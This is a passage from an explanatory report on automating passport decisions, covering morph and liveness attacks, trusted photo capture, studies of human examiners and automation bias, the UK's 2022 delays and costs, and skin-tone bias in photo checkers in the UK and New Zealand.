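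Older experiments had similar results. The University of York (2017) reported that people and smartphone software both often failed to distinguish morphs from the faces used to make them. In a University of Lincoln study described in Medical Xpress' *Two fraudsters, one passport* (2019), computers detected morphs more accurately than people did. Most of the people tested were not passport examiners with time to check earlier photos and question the applicant, so their scores may understate how well a careful office can detect morphs. The Norwegian ID Centre has developed morph detection training for government examiners, but Robertson's result is a reason not to expect too much from training alone.

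The evidence weakens one argument for having an examiner glance at every renewal, since a brief check will probably not reveal a morph of two people who look alike. An examiner is more useful once something else has raised a suspicion, because only a person can weigh an odd score against the applicant's explanation and ask for a new photo.

### False faces and false images

When an applicant takes a photo at home, the passport office doesn't know what was in front of the camera. A fraudster can show the camera a false face, such as a printed picture, a mask or a video on another screen, which specialists call a presentation attack. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera by feeding an image or video directly into the application software.

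A liveness check is the usual defence against presentation attacks. *Digital Identity Biometrics*, from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, gives a photo of someone else and a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image or video) as examples of what the department's check should detect. To stop an injection, the software also has to establish that the picture came from the camera. A product can be good at detecting presentation attacks but poor at stopping injections, or the reverse.

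Neither check establishes who the applicant is. An impostor who presents their own face passes a liveness check, so the passport office still needs to compare the face with a photo it trusts.

Both kinds of attack have happened in live use. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, the Australian immigration official Jason Prince describes both in attacks on his department's mobile visa app, and suspects that travel and immigration agents were responsible in most cases. The department's staff review the riskier applicants and check samples of cases that would normally get no human review, including ones the software has passed. A passport office could sample its automatic approvals in the same way.

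ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. A laboratory tries a range of false faces and reports how many succeed. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a buyer or regulator has to choose one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, sorts attacks into three levels of difficulty, from a printed photo to a realistic mask. A product tested only with printed photos may offer little protection against the hardest attacks, even if its certificate is valid.

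New Zealand has set pass marks for liveness checks by accredited digital identity providers, though not specifically for passport issuance. According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand sets thresholds for liveness detection in rules defining trusted assurance*, a check must resist at least 95% of attacks at the standard level of assurance and 99% at the higher levels. Providers must document tests that cover both injection attacks and false faces, and make the results available for audit.

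To show 99% resistance with reasonable confidence, a laboratory would need about 300 attempts with no successes. A fraudster's chance of success also depends on the number of tries allowed. If each try had an independent 1% chance, ten tries would succeed about 10% of the time. With a 5% chance per try, they would succeed about 40% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but a limit on retries is an extra protection that is easy to add. It also makes applying harder for an honest person with a poor camera.

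### Controlling the camera or checking the picture

Since 1 May 2025, German passport offices have generally accepted only digital photos, taken either at the office or by an approved photographer who sends them through a secure system. Applicants no longer hand over the picture, so they have no opportunity to alter it. Germany had reason to worry about altered photos because activists had got a photomontage into a passport in 2018, which Ngan and Grother list among the known cases.

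NIST considers this kind of prevention the most effective defence. Ngan and Grother most trust a photo taken in person with a trained attendant present. Approved photographers in town halls or post offices can shorten the journey if the authorities vet them and the picture goes straight to the issuing agency. A secure photo booth or phone app is less trusted because the equipment has to detect false faces and tampering without an attendant.

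In April 2025 New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs invited bids for a "genuine face capture solution" to help people take a good selfie when applying for a passport or verifying themselves with RealMe, the government's online identity service. It also asked for more checks on the photos. The department says in RNZ's *Internal Affairs seeks new 'face capture solution'* (2025) that staff had to review photos manually with its existing technology, and that it wanted to simplify this and cut costs.

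The new system has to detect presentation attacks, injection attacks and morphs, and the supplier must be able to upgrade it as threats change. According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand seeks selfie guidance, liveness capabilities for biometric capture*, it must return 80% of results within 30 seconds and 99% within a minute, under a seven-year contract that the department can extend two years at a time. Seven years is a long time in this field, since NIST's figures for the best detectors changed greatly between 2020 and 2025. The reported requirements include no minimum detection rate for morphs, which would have been a better measure of security than response times.

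A live selfie doesn't necessarily protect the photo in the passport. Legit.ng's *New Zealand Releases Passport Application Guidelines for New Citizens* describes a procedure in which applicants take a live photo only to confirm their identity and supply the passport photo as a separate file. The passport photo can't be a selfie, but a trusted friend or relative may take it. An applicant could therefore pass the liveness check with a real face and still submit a morph as the passport photo. The department could test for this by using a differential detector to compare the passport photo with the live one.

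If trusted capture took each applicant an extra hour, a million renewals would take a million hours, and the burden would be heaviest for disabled people, people in remote places and citizens abroad. With home capture instead, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, about 10,000 honest applicants would have to travel to a trusted site. Ngan and Grother describe a similar arrangement, in which the office sends only suspicious cases to a staffed site, and note that it assumes applicants can reach one.

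Home capture is less secure because, on the 2026 figures, 28 of every 100 morphs would get past a differential detector, and a single-image detector could miss most morphs made with unfamiliar software. Home capture may also work less well for some groups. Biometric Update reports that an evaluation of New Zealand's public-sector face matching found a slightly higher false match rate for Māori and Pasifika participants, which the department attributed partly to image quality. Guidance on taking better selfies might reduce that difference, but a strict liveness check could exclude more people with old phones.

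Secure photo capture in shops is a middle option. Warehouse Stationery, a New Zealand chain, is installing a new passport photo system in its 68 stores, and Biometric Update's *Brands NZ rolls out upgraded ID Station passport and ID photo system* says the technology already supports secure capture in shops in parts of Europe. Secure capture makes morphs harder to submit only if it's compulsory, because a fraudster can avoid it if the passport office also accepts a file from a friend. Most countries still refuse selfies, according to Biometric Update, although the United States plans to allow photos taken at home.

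Home capture with a live comparison seems a reasonable risk for renewals when the applicant has a reliable earlier photo and a good match. A first passport needs more caution because every later renewal will depend on its photo.

### When a wrong photo becomes the reference

Each accepted photo can become the reference for judging the next one. If the British system wrongly accepts a photo in 2026, it will use that photo as its reference in 2036.

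Once a morphed photo is on file, a new photo of either contributor may match it at renewal. Morph detectors will find nothing wrong with the new photo because it is unaltered. If the second contributor renews, the latest photo on file will show only that person, and their later photos will match it more strongly than the renewal photo matched the morph. Each renewal makes the original mistake harder to detect, even if the software is working as intended.

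Comparing the new photo with every earlier one, as Ngan and Grother suggest, can expose an impostor who matches the last photo but not one from 20 years ago. Honest applicants' faces also change in 20 years, so an office would have to accept more referrals or allow for age when it interprets the scores. If the first photo was a morph, the file contains no earlier, unaltered photo of the rightful holder.

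Trusted capture could uncover some of the morphed photos that passport offices have already accepted. When a passport holder comes in for a supervised photo, the office can run a differential test, which checks the photo on file against the new one, known to be genuine. Germany's rules could therefore help expose morphs accepted before 2025 as people renew their passports, if its offices make that comparison.

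The same chain can make an honest person look like an impostor to the examiner. If a man's brother has obtained a passport in his name using an ordinary photo, the man's own face may not match the picture on file when he next applies, and the software will refer him to an examiner.

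## Experiments on human reviewers

Whether an examiner would clear that man, or would have stopped his brother years earlier, depends on how well people compare the faces of strangers. The psychologist Megan Papesh says research shows that people are worse with unfamiliar faces than with familiar ones. Most people assume they are equally good with both, and they do recognise their friends in almost any photo. Medical Xpress' *Study shows face matching for passports and IDs incredibly fallible* (2014) reports that people get between 10% and 20% of comparisons wrong under ideal laboratory conditions, and do much worse in realistic ones.

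### Passport officers in Sydney

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working hours. The officers had been in the job for more than eight years on average. They routinely compared faces when serving people at the counter, processing renewals and looking for people with two passports. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature.

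In the main test, 34 students played applicants and 30 officers sat at their own desks. A student handed over a numbered card, the officer typed in the number, and a photo appeared on a laptop for ten seconds. About half the time it showed the student. Otherwise it showed whichever fellow student the experimenter thought looked most like them. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether the photo was theirs. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and wrongly accepted 14% of the photos of someone else.

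The 14% rate comes from about 400 attempts and may understate how often real impostors succeed. The photos were only a few days old, and the experimenter had to find each lookalike among 17 people of the same sex, whereas a fraudster can search much more widely. The rate could also be too high, because an examiner checking a renewal on screen can take longer than ten seconds.

Two years later, the researchers ran a test closer to a passport renewal, in which 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photos with no time limit. Each pair contained a new photo and either a two-year-old photo or one from an official document. Across both groups, people accepted only 71% of the genuine pairs and wrongly accepted about 11% of the mismatched ones. The officers took much longer than the students but were more accurate in only one of the four conditions, when a genuine pair included an official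 photo. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, against 81% for the general population, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Experience made no difference in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from practice because they rarely find out whether they were right. Papesh, in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested more than 800 American notaries, who routinely check identity documents, and found that they did no better than untrained people. However, Wirth and Carbon, cited in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), found that German passport officers did better than novices. Officers with longer service did worse, so the advantage may have come from their initial training.

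Accuracy also varied widely between officers. Some in Sydney got every answer right on a test, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

### Choosing from the software's candidates

An examiner who reviews the results of a duplicate search has a harder task, because the software has already picked out the most similar faces in the database. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, reproduced this task with real passport photos. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photos for each applicant and returned the eight closest faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's own earlier photo. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

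Ordinary passport officers, who did about 60 of these checks a day at work, and untrained people were both right 48% of the time. Seven specialists, who examine faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, were right 69% of the time. Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50% and found no duplicates.

The specialists did better than everybody else because they less often chose the wrong face. When the applicant's photo was in the list, they were just as likely as the others to say it wasn't. In a passport office, choosing any face, even the wrong one, would presumably start an investigation. The specialists might therefore not have flagged many more frauds than the ordinary officers, but they would have cast suspicion on fewer honest people.

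Children's faces were harder to match than adults'. In a separate experiment, students were 45% accurate with photos of adults in their forties and 39% accurate with photos of children aged 6 to 13, even though the children's photos were taken about six years apart and the adults' nearly ten.

White and colleagues conclude that an office should estimate the combined accuracy of its software and users by halving the software's accuracy in benchmark tests. The software they used put the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches of police photos, which gives a combined estimate of about 45%. The rule is rough and applies to candidate lists, not to the one-to-one comparison at renewal. Better software doesn't solve the problem, because software that searches a huge database well also finds strangers who look very like the applicant.

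### Specialists, gifted amateurs and algorithms

In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues published a comparison of people and algorithms on the same photos. The 184 participants included 57 forensic specialists in face comparison and 13 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The others were fingerprint examiners, students and facial reviewers, who also compare faces for a living. Each participant judged 20 difficult pairs of photos on a seven-point scale, from certain that they showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

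Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Unlocking the power of partnership*. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person or an algorithm rates a randomly chosen genuine pair higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The participants averaged 0.80, and the best of the four algorithms scored 0.958. The test had 12 genuine and 8 mismatched pairs, so that algorithm put 92 of the 96 possible combinations in the right order. Specialists and super-recognisers generally beat novices on such tests, but specialists vary widely and a few novices do better than some of them.

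The researchers then converted the algorithm's scores to the same scale as people's ratings and averaged them with each person's ratings. This helped most when the person and the algorithm were about equally accurate. When they did this for everyone, the mean AUC was 0.944, far better than people alone but slightly worse than the algorithm alone. When they did it only for people whose AUC was within 0.188 of the algorithm's, and used the algorithm alone for the rest, the mean rose to 0.975. People noticeably worse than the algorithm could therefore still improve its answers.

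The pattern was similar in an older test of 73 people and 84 pairs. The algorithm scored 0.947 alone, an average of 0.962 when combined with each person, and 0.969 when combined only with people close to it in ability. About a quarter of the individual combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off for "close" using the same people on whom they measured the gain, so an office that applied their rule to new staff might gain a little less.

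These algorithms date from 2015 and 2017. As software becomes more accurate, fewer people come close enough to its accuracy to improve its results, and no one can improve the results of software that makes no errors. The research system that Mueller and colleagues used judged all 160 of their pairs correctly, while people working alone scored well below that.

Newer experiments let people see the software's answer before deciding, which is closer to what happens in a passport office. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 Americans were right 65% of the time alone and 79% with the software's help, while the software alone was right 92% of the time. The real system had made no mistakes on the 78 pairs, but the researchers lowered its accuracy to 92% by reversing its answers on six of the closest cases, to see whether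 anybody would notice.

People did better against older software in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. The free program Facenet was right about 93% of the time, and 30 of the 94 participants were more accurate than it without seeing its answers. When participants saw its answers but weren't told how accurate it was, 40 were more accurate than it. Neither experiment used passport officers, so they don't show how a trained examiner would do alongside current software.

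### When nearly every applicant is honest

About half of the photos in the Sydney tests showed the wrong person, compared with almost none in a passport office. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. If that is right, an officer checking 60 candidate lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, or less often if some of the fraudsters had no earlier photo on file.

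People tend to miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) showed people pairs of photos taken about a year and a half apart and varied the share of mismatched pairs. According to Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25% of the mismatches when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. The effect persisted when Papesh and Goldinger let participants correct their answers, made them state how certain they were, or offered them a second look.

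Some experiments have not found that people miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. In one earlier series, people detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. At 2%, each participant sees very few mismatches, so an experiment could easily fail to detect a moderate effect. Still, because the results conflict, an office shouldn't assume that its examiners' miss rate doubles when fraud is rare.

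Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, explains how people can miss more without getting any worse at seeing differences. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells genuine pairs from mismatched ones, from the criterion, which is how much resemblance the person demands before answering "same". The criterion works like the software's threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is

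d′ = z(share of genuine pairs accepted) − z(share of mismatched pairs accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the officers facing live applicants in Sydney, this gives z(0.94) − z(0.14) = 1.555 + 1.080 = 2.635.

Officers who rejected 6% of valid photos would question 60,000 honest people in a million renewals, which is too many for a passport office. If they relaxed their criterion until they rejected only 1%, with the same sensitivity, z for the mismatched photos would be 2.326 − 2.635 = −0.309, and they would accept 38% of impostors instead of 14%. The same calculation gives about 70% for the photo-to-photo results. These figures are rough because they treat a group's average as if it were one person's, but they suggest that a reviewer who must also let honest applicants through quickly would accept more than 14% of impostors.

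*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites evidence that people become considerably less accurate on mismatched pairs over a single long session.

### When the software has already answered

An examiner who reviews the software's decisions usually knows what it decided. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should question it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured this bias in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, using a paper questionnaire that showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the photos, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human reviewer. Each pair had one label in half of the labelled questionnaires and the opposite label in the rest, so the labels contained no information. The analysis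 included 343 people after exclusions.

| What volunteers saw | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels didn't measurably change how well the volunteers could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, but they made the volunteers more inclined to give the answer on the label. It made no difference whether the volunteers thought a label came from a person or a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted people than computers. The effect was limited, as volunteers accepted only a quarter of the mismatched pairs labelled "same person".

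Fysh and Bindemann found that people followed the labels on photos even after being told to ignore them. Software may influence reviewers more when it is usually right. Kokje and colleagues found that people who had just completed a round in which every label was correct then relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when wrong ones appeared. An examiner checking a good system's approvals would see a very long run of correct answers.

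The software also has more influence when people are unsure. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found this with masked faces. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants switched to the software's wrong answer about a third of the time when their first answer was a guess, and about 7% of the time when they had been certain. Seeing the wrong answers reduced accuracy on those pairs by 31% when people had viewed the photos for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had viewed them for two or five seconds. The photos disappeared before participants answered, whereas an examiner could look again.

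People also overrule software when it is right. Mueller and colleagues told 110 Londoners that the software they were using had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar photos. It correctly judged every pair in the experiment, a tenth of which were mismatches. Participants could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but none did. Telling people how far to trust the software may not fix this. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the same program was either 95% or 70% accurate. The lower figure made them do worse when the program was right, but appeared to help them when it was wrong.

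### Impostors who fool both

To estimate what an examiner adds, an office needs to know how often the examiner would catch the impostors whom the software passes. Suppose 1,000 impostors each try to renew the passport of someone they closely resemble, and the software passes 20 of them. This 2% rate is hypothetical, and it is much higher than the false match rates in NIST's tests because these impostors chose victims who look like them. An examiner then reviews the 20 and can stop any of them.

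If the examiner misses 14%, as the Sydney officers did, about three of the 20 get through:

0.02 × 0.14 = 0.0028, or 0.28% of the 1,000

This multiplication is correct only if the software's and the examiner's errors are independent, meaning that the impostors who fooled the software are no harder for the examiner to detect than any others. If the examiner misses all 20 of them, 2% of the impostors get through. The examiner's miss rate over all 1,000 could still be 14%, so an ordinary test of examiners wouldn't reveal the problem.

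| Examiner's miss rate among the 20 | Impostors who get through |
|---|---|
| 14%, as in Sydney | about 3 |
| 38%, the estimate for a more lenient criterion | about 8 |
| 100%, with complete overlap | 20 |

The evidence suggests that people and software make some of the same mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's ratings of genuine pairs and the software's scores. For mismatched pairs, which matter more here, the correlations were lower and, with only 16 pairs, could have been due to chance. Identical twins are difficult for both people and software. But software also makes some mistakes that are obvious to a person, such as matching two people who appear to be of different sexes, and an examiner would catch most of those. The true figure therefore probably lies between the extremes, and an office could find it by showing examiners the lookalikes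 that its own software accepts.

The calculation also assumes that the 980 impostors the software didn't match are all refused. In an approve-only system, an examiner can still approve them. An examiner who only compared the two photos again and missed 14% of impostors would approve about 137 of them, far more than the 20 the software passed. A referral for a failed face match therefore needs a different kind of check, such as an interview or a call to a referee.

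### What the photos leave out

All of these experiments reduce the examiner's job to comparing faces. White and colleagues didn't tell their student applicants which photo had come up, so that officers couldn't take nervousness as a clue. In their later study, they describe the candidate list as one of many checks an officer makes on an application. Howard and colleagues point out that a person can also notice suspicious behaviour or rule out a match using other information.

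An examiner might see that three unrelated applicants have given the same phone number, or that the signature on a renewal looks nothing like the old one. Software can check for shared phone numbers if somebody thinks of the rule beforehand, but a person can notice oddities that nobody listed. At an interview, the examiner can also follow up a hesitant answer. Documents require a different kind of judgement, as do honest applicants with unusual histories, such as an adult whose birth was never registered.

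The experiments do not measure how much fraud examiners catch in these ways, and it may not be much. In the 2009 case that GAO found in the United States, a specialist approved an application in a dead person's name despite several warning signs. More information can also distract people. Fysh and Bindemann note that people compare faces less accurately when a photo appears in a realistic identity document than when it appears alone.

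Examiners have the least information when an adult renews a passport with unchanged details, because there is usually no interview and hardly any paperwork. The photo experiments are a reasonable guide to what the office loses by removing the examiner from these renewals, but a much weaker guide for first passports, children's passports and changes of name.

### Choosing, training and combining reviewers

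Choosing better reviewers looks more promising than training the existing ones. White and colleagues argue for selection because people differ widely in ability and keep roughly the same rank when retested. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that super-recognisers scored 76% on the Australian candidate-list test, compared with 69% for forensic specialists and 46% for students. The study included only seven super-recognisers, so their lead over the specialists could be due to chance, but their lead over the students is too large for chance to explain.

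An office that recruited super-recognisers should still monitor how often they reject honest applicants. Howard and colleagues cite evidence that super-recognisers require more resemblance than others do before judging that a difficult pair shows the same person. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that they also tend to give highly confident answers, while forensic specialists use the whole rating scale and agree with one another more. The specialists' less certain answers could be more useful to an office that wants to know which cases need another look.

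The feature-by-feature course in Sydney had no detectable benefit. Training that tells people after each comparison whether they were right has shown some promise, but White and colleagues describe the gains as modest. They can't say how much of the forensic specialists' skill comes from training, since the specialists may have been good at the task to begin with and also learn by discussing cases with colleagues. Breaks don't seem to be enough to counter fatigue. In *Face matching in a long task* (2015), neither enforced rest nor moving people between desks kept their accuracy from falling.

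In Phillips and colleagues' analysis of the 2018 data, averaging the ratings of two people paired at random raised mean accuracy, measured by AUC, from 0.80 to 0.87. The best set of pairs reached 0.96, about the same as the algorithm, but the researchers could find those pairs only because they already had everyone's results. A passport office would have to test its staff first and then pair people of similar ability. It would also need two examiners for each case, which is affordable for a few thousand referrals but not for every renewal.

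The same approach could reduce automation bias. If examiners rate the photos before they see the software's answer, the office can combine two independent judgements. If they must see the answer first, a similarity score seems safer than just the word "match". Mueller and colleagues found that people told matching from non-matching pairs equally well with either, but those shown only the verdict were more inclined to accept pairs as matches, and were overconfident when the software's score was close to its threshold.

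Offices could also measure their examiners' errors during normal work. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to candidate lists, so that managers can see how many their staff find. Offices where people review renewals could similarly add photos of lookalikes and tell examiners afterwards which ones they missed. Examiners would then get feedback they normally lack, and would see mismatches more often than they do from real fraud.

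## Results and complaints from systems in use

A working passport office produces evidence that an experiment can't, including how long applicants wait, what the work costs and what people complain about. Britain's system came under severe strain in 2022, when people who had put off applying during the pandemic began to apply.

### The British passport delays of 2022

HM Passport Office usually receives about seven million applications a year. In 2020 it received four million, and it estimated that around five million people delayed applying over 2020 and 2021. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined what happened when travel restrictions ended. Its *Investigation into the performance of HM Passport Office* (2022) reports that the Passport Office received 7.2 million applications between January and September 2022 and processed 6.9 million, 21% more than in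 the same months of 2019. About 95% of applicants got their passports within ten weeks, but some 360,000 waited longer.

The office had expected a surge and calculated that it needed 2,100 more staff. It gained about 1,100, most of them temporary. It fell short partly because 47% of the people it offered jobs to didn't take them. It also received 340,000 applications in the busiest week of May, compared with a weekly average of 205,000 during its busiest period in 2019.

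The digital system, DAP, could handle 45,000 applications a day by July 2021 but needed to handle about 60,000 at the peak. Developers stopped extending it to new types of application to work on increasing its capacity. They also built a "throttle", a waiting area for applications that had not yet entered DAP. At the busiest times it held as many as 136,000 applications, a little over two days' worth at the peak rate.

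DAP also lacked some features. Staff couldn't prioritise an application or link those of siblings who relied on the same documents. DAP automatically sent back some applications, including requests for braille passports and cases in which an online referee had answered no to a question. In all, the office had to move 134,000 applications to its older, paper-based system. A contractor extracted each one from DAP, created a paper file and sent it to the right office. The application then appeared in the records as a new one, which could make it seem as much as four weeks newer than it was, and some applicants who phoned were wrongly told that they were still within the ten weeks.

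Even if every transferred application had taken more than ten weeks, the transfers would account for only 37% of the long waits. But they also slowed other work, because the office had trained many new staff to use DAP and had to retrain people for the paper system. In April the contractor completed 42% of its actions within 48 hours, against a target of 95%. It sometimes took two weeks to register an application on DAP, and faster automated checks can't shorten that delay because it occurs before the software receives the application.

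The National Audit Office gives the median wait, which half of applicants exceeded, and the share of British applications completed within ten weeks:

| Month of completion, 2022 | Straightforward: median wait | Straightforward: within ten weeks | Others: median wait | Others: within ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.1 days | 99.9% | 13.3 days | 93.9% |
| May | 15.1 days | 99.1% | 25.1 days | 90.7% |
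| August | 19.5 days | 92.0% | 44.7 days | 72.0% |
| September | 11.7 days | 98.4% | 28.7 days | 81.9% |

Straightforward applications, including most renewals, are those that need no further information. DAP is most likely to approve these automatically, but the table doesn't measure the benefit of automation, because an examiner would also finish a complete renewal sooner than a case that required letters back and forth.

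Staff numbers are a better, though still crude, guide to how much work automation saved. The office had the equivalent of 4,469 full-time staff in March 2022, 13% more than in March 2020 and 22% more than in March 2018. The extra staff could therefore account for much or all of the 21% rise in processed applications. Many of them were new, and some staff were answering complaints, so automation may have saved more work than this comparison suggests, though not enough to prevent the delays.

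The passport office had also prepared for the surge by halving the number of interviews with first-time applicants. This saves staff time without any software, but an interview is one of the few ways to check the identity of someone who has never had a passport. The National Audit Office was investigating delays and did not assess whether more impostors got passports.

### Savings and speed since 2022

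The Home Office's *New fees for passport applications* (2026) says that in 2025 the passport office processed within three weeks 99.7% of standard British applications that needed no further information. A minister put the share at over 98.5% in a parliamentary answer the same month, the Home Office's *Passports* (2026), which also excluded applications needing further information.

That condition excludes some of the people whom automation could inconvenience most. If DAP refers an honest applicant and the examiner asks for another document, the application is not counted in the figure, however long it takes. The published performance could therefore stay almost the same even if the software referred too many people.

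Part of the improvement since 2022 is a return to earlier performance. The office's standard for straightforward applications was three weeks until March 2021, and the median wait was about a week in January 2022, before demand surged. Steadier demand and the larger workforce may have contributed as much to performance in 2025 as further automation did.

The expected financial benefits are modest. In its 2024 assessment, the Home Office put the programme's lifetime cost at £1.0 billion and spending to date at about £315 million. It expected completing the programme to bring benefits of £43.7 million over eight years, discounted to present value. That is about £5.5 million a year, a little over 1% of the £470 million the passport office collected in fees in 2021–22.

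These benefits come from needing fewer staff and from cheaper contracts once the systems are in house, and the Home Office does not separate the two. It would save money on contracts even if an examiner read every application. The estimate also covers only the decision to finish the programme, so it may leave out savings from automation already in use. The assessment gives a much larger net value of £229.1 million and does not explain the difference. Most of the difference may be the cost of keeping the old systems running. All these figures are the Home Office's own forecasts.

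Passport fees have not fallen. An adult applying online paid £75.50 at the time of the 2022 investigation, and the Home Office set out a fee of £102 from April 2026. Fees also pay for consular help and for processing British citizens at the border, so the increase doesn't prove that decisions have become more expensive. The Home Office's *UK passport fees transparency data* (2026) lists the unit cost of each type of application. If the definitions stayed the same, the unit cost of an online adult renewal over several years would be a better guide to savings than the fee, though changes in pay and contracts would affect it as well as automation.

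### The British photo checker

Public complaints have often concerned the photo-quality check, which the Home Office introduced in 2016. In 2019 the department answered a freedom of information request from Sam Smith of medConfidential, a campaign group. Bailiwick Express reported that the department's research had found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photo, but "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy".

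Good overall performance can hide a serious problem for a small group. If the checker wrongly failed 40% of photos from a group that made up one in 20 applicants, and 5% of everyone else's, it would still wrongly fail under 7% of photos overall. The quoted reply doesn't include figures on how much difficulty either group had. The BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin* calls the technology facial recognition, though the problem the department disclosed concerned photo quality.

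The BBC later measured the difference itself. It collected 1,130 photos of politicians from parliaments around the world, all of which met the Home Office's rules, and recorded each person's sex and skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin colour. It then put every photo through the checker without submitting an application. The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) reports how often the checker called a photo poor:

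| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 22% | 14% |
| **Men** | 15% | 9% |

Because all the photos met the rules, these are rates of wrong warnings. Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reviewed the BBC's code and reproduced the results. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 280 photos, and the gap of 13 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men would have a margin of error of about six points. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men is only just larger than chance might produce.

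Sex mattered about as much as skin tone, since lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men had nearly the same rate. The BBC also found that the checker was four times as likely to give a poor rating to photos of women with the darkest skin as to photos of women with the lightest. This fits the department's earlier finding about very dark skin but not its finding about very light skin. Politicians' portraits may differ from photos people take at home, so the rates for actual applicants could be higher or lower.

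Applicants could override the checker. Elaine Owusu, a student from London, got a warning with each of five photos that her mouth looked open. She wrote a note explaining that it was closed, and the office accepted her photo. Cat Hallam, a learning technologist, told the BBC that she had tried ten photos over a week and the checker had rated every one poor. An override is less useful to applicants who believe the warning, or who pay for a new photo to avoid trouble. Overriding the checker also sends the application to an examiner, so a checker that wrongly fails more darker-skinned women will exclude more of them from automatic approval.

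Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to ‘biased’ biometric passport scanning software* reports that the passport office confirmed in February 2020 that its supplier's updated algorithm addressed the problem, and confirmed in March 2021 that it had not deployed the update. The BBC's test in 2020 therefore measured the older version. TNW later reported that the checker had shown Joris Lechêne, a Black model and activist, messages that his mouth might be open and that the software had trouble telling his image from the background. His photo showed a closed mouth and a contrasting grey background.

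In January 2024 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would review the checker so that it didn't fail acceptable photos because of ethnic differences. The Home Office minister replied in *Passports* (2024) that applicants could override the result and a human would then assess the picture. Asked in a second question about a review of the algorithm regardless of human intervention, the Home Office replied that a leading technology provider supplied the algorithm and that "extensive testing" had optimised it. The reply gave no error rates for different groups and did not promise the review.

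Extensive testing may well have improved the checker since 2020, but the department's assurance doesn't show whether the gap has closed. The department could repeat the BBC's test on the current version with a few thousand acceptable photos. It could also count how often examiners accept photos after an override, but this would miss people who gave up and took another picture.

### A rejected photo in New Zealand

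In December 2016 Richard Lee, a 22-year-old student who was born in Taiwan and grew up in New Zealand, tried to renew his New Zealand passport online. The photo checker rejected his photo with a message that his eyes were closed, though they were open. He contacted the Department of Internal Affairs to ask about the rejection, according to Resonate's *New Zealand passport facial recognition robot tells Asian applicant to open his eyes* (2016).

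A department spokesman gave a different explanation in *New Zealand passport robot tells applicant of Asian descent to open eyes*, a Reuters report published by SBS News. He said the lighting in the photo was uneven and the message about closed eyes was generic. The department accepted a later photo, and Lee renewed his passport. Lee said there were "no hard feelings". Neither report says whether an official could have overridden the checker and accepted the first photo.

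The explanation is plausible, but the generic message was still a problem because people told to open eyes that are already open don't learn that they need to move a lamp. The spokesman also said that the department rejected up to 20% of photos submitted online, most commonly because the subject's eyes were closed. That figure includes photos that did break the rules, so it isn't comparable with the BBC's rates. The department would have had to compare error rates on acceptable photos across groups to find out whether the checker treated applicants of Asian descent worse.

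### Why complaints don't reveal wrongful approvals

Lee and Owusu knew immediately that the software had made a mistake, and both had a reason to report it. A successful impostor won't report a wrongful approval, and the victim may not know about it. An office could therefore receive thousands of complaints about its photo checker and none about wrongful approvals, even if wrongful approvals were the more serious problem.

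The frauds a passport office discovers are a biased sample, because record checks and alert border guards each find only certain kinds. If the number of discovered frauds doubles, fraud may have increased or investigators may have looked harder.

The Home Office regularly publishes passport data, including the number of applications, the number still in the system and the results of applicant surveys. These figures can reveal a backlog or unhappy customers, but they would not distinguish a passport issued quickly to an impostor from one issued quickly to the rightful applicant.

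### What random re-examination could establish

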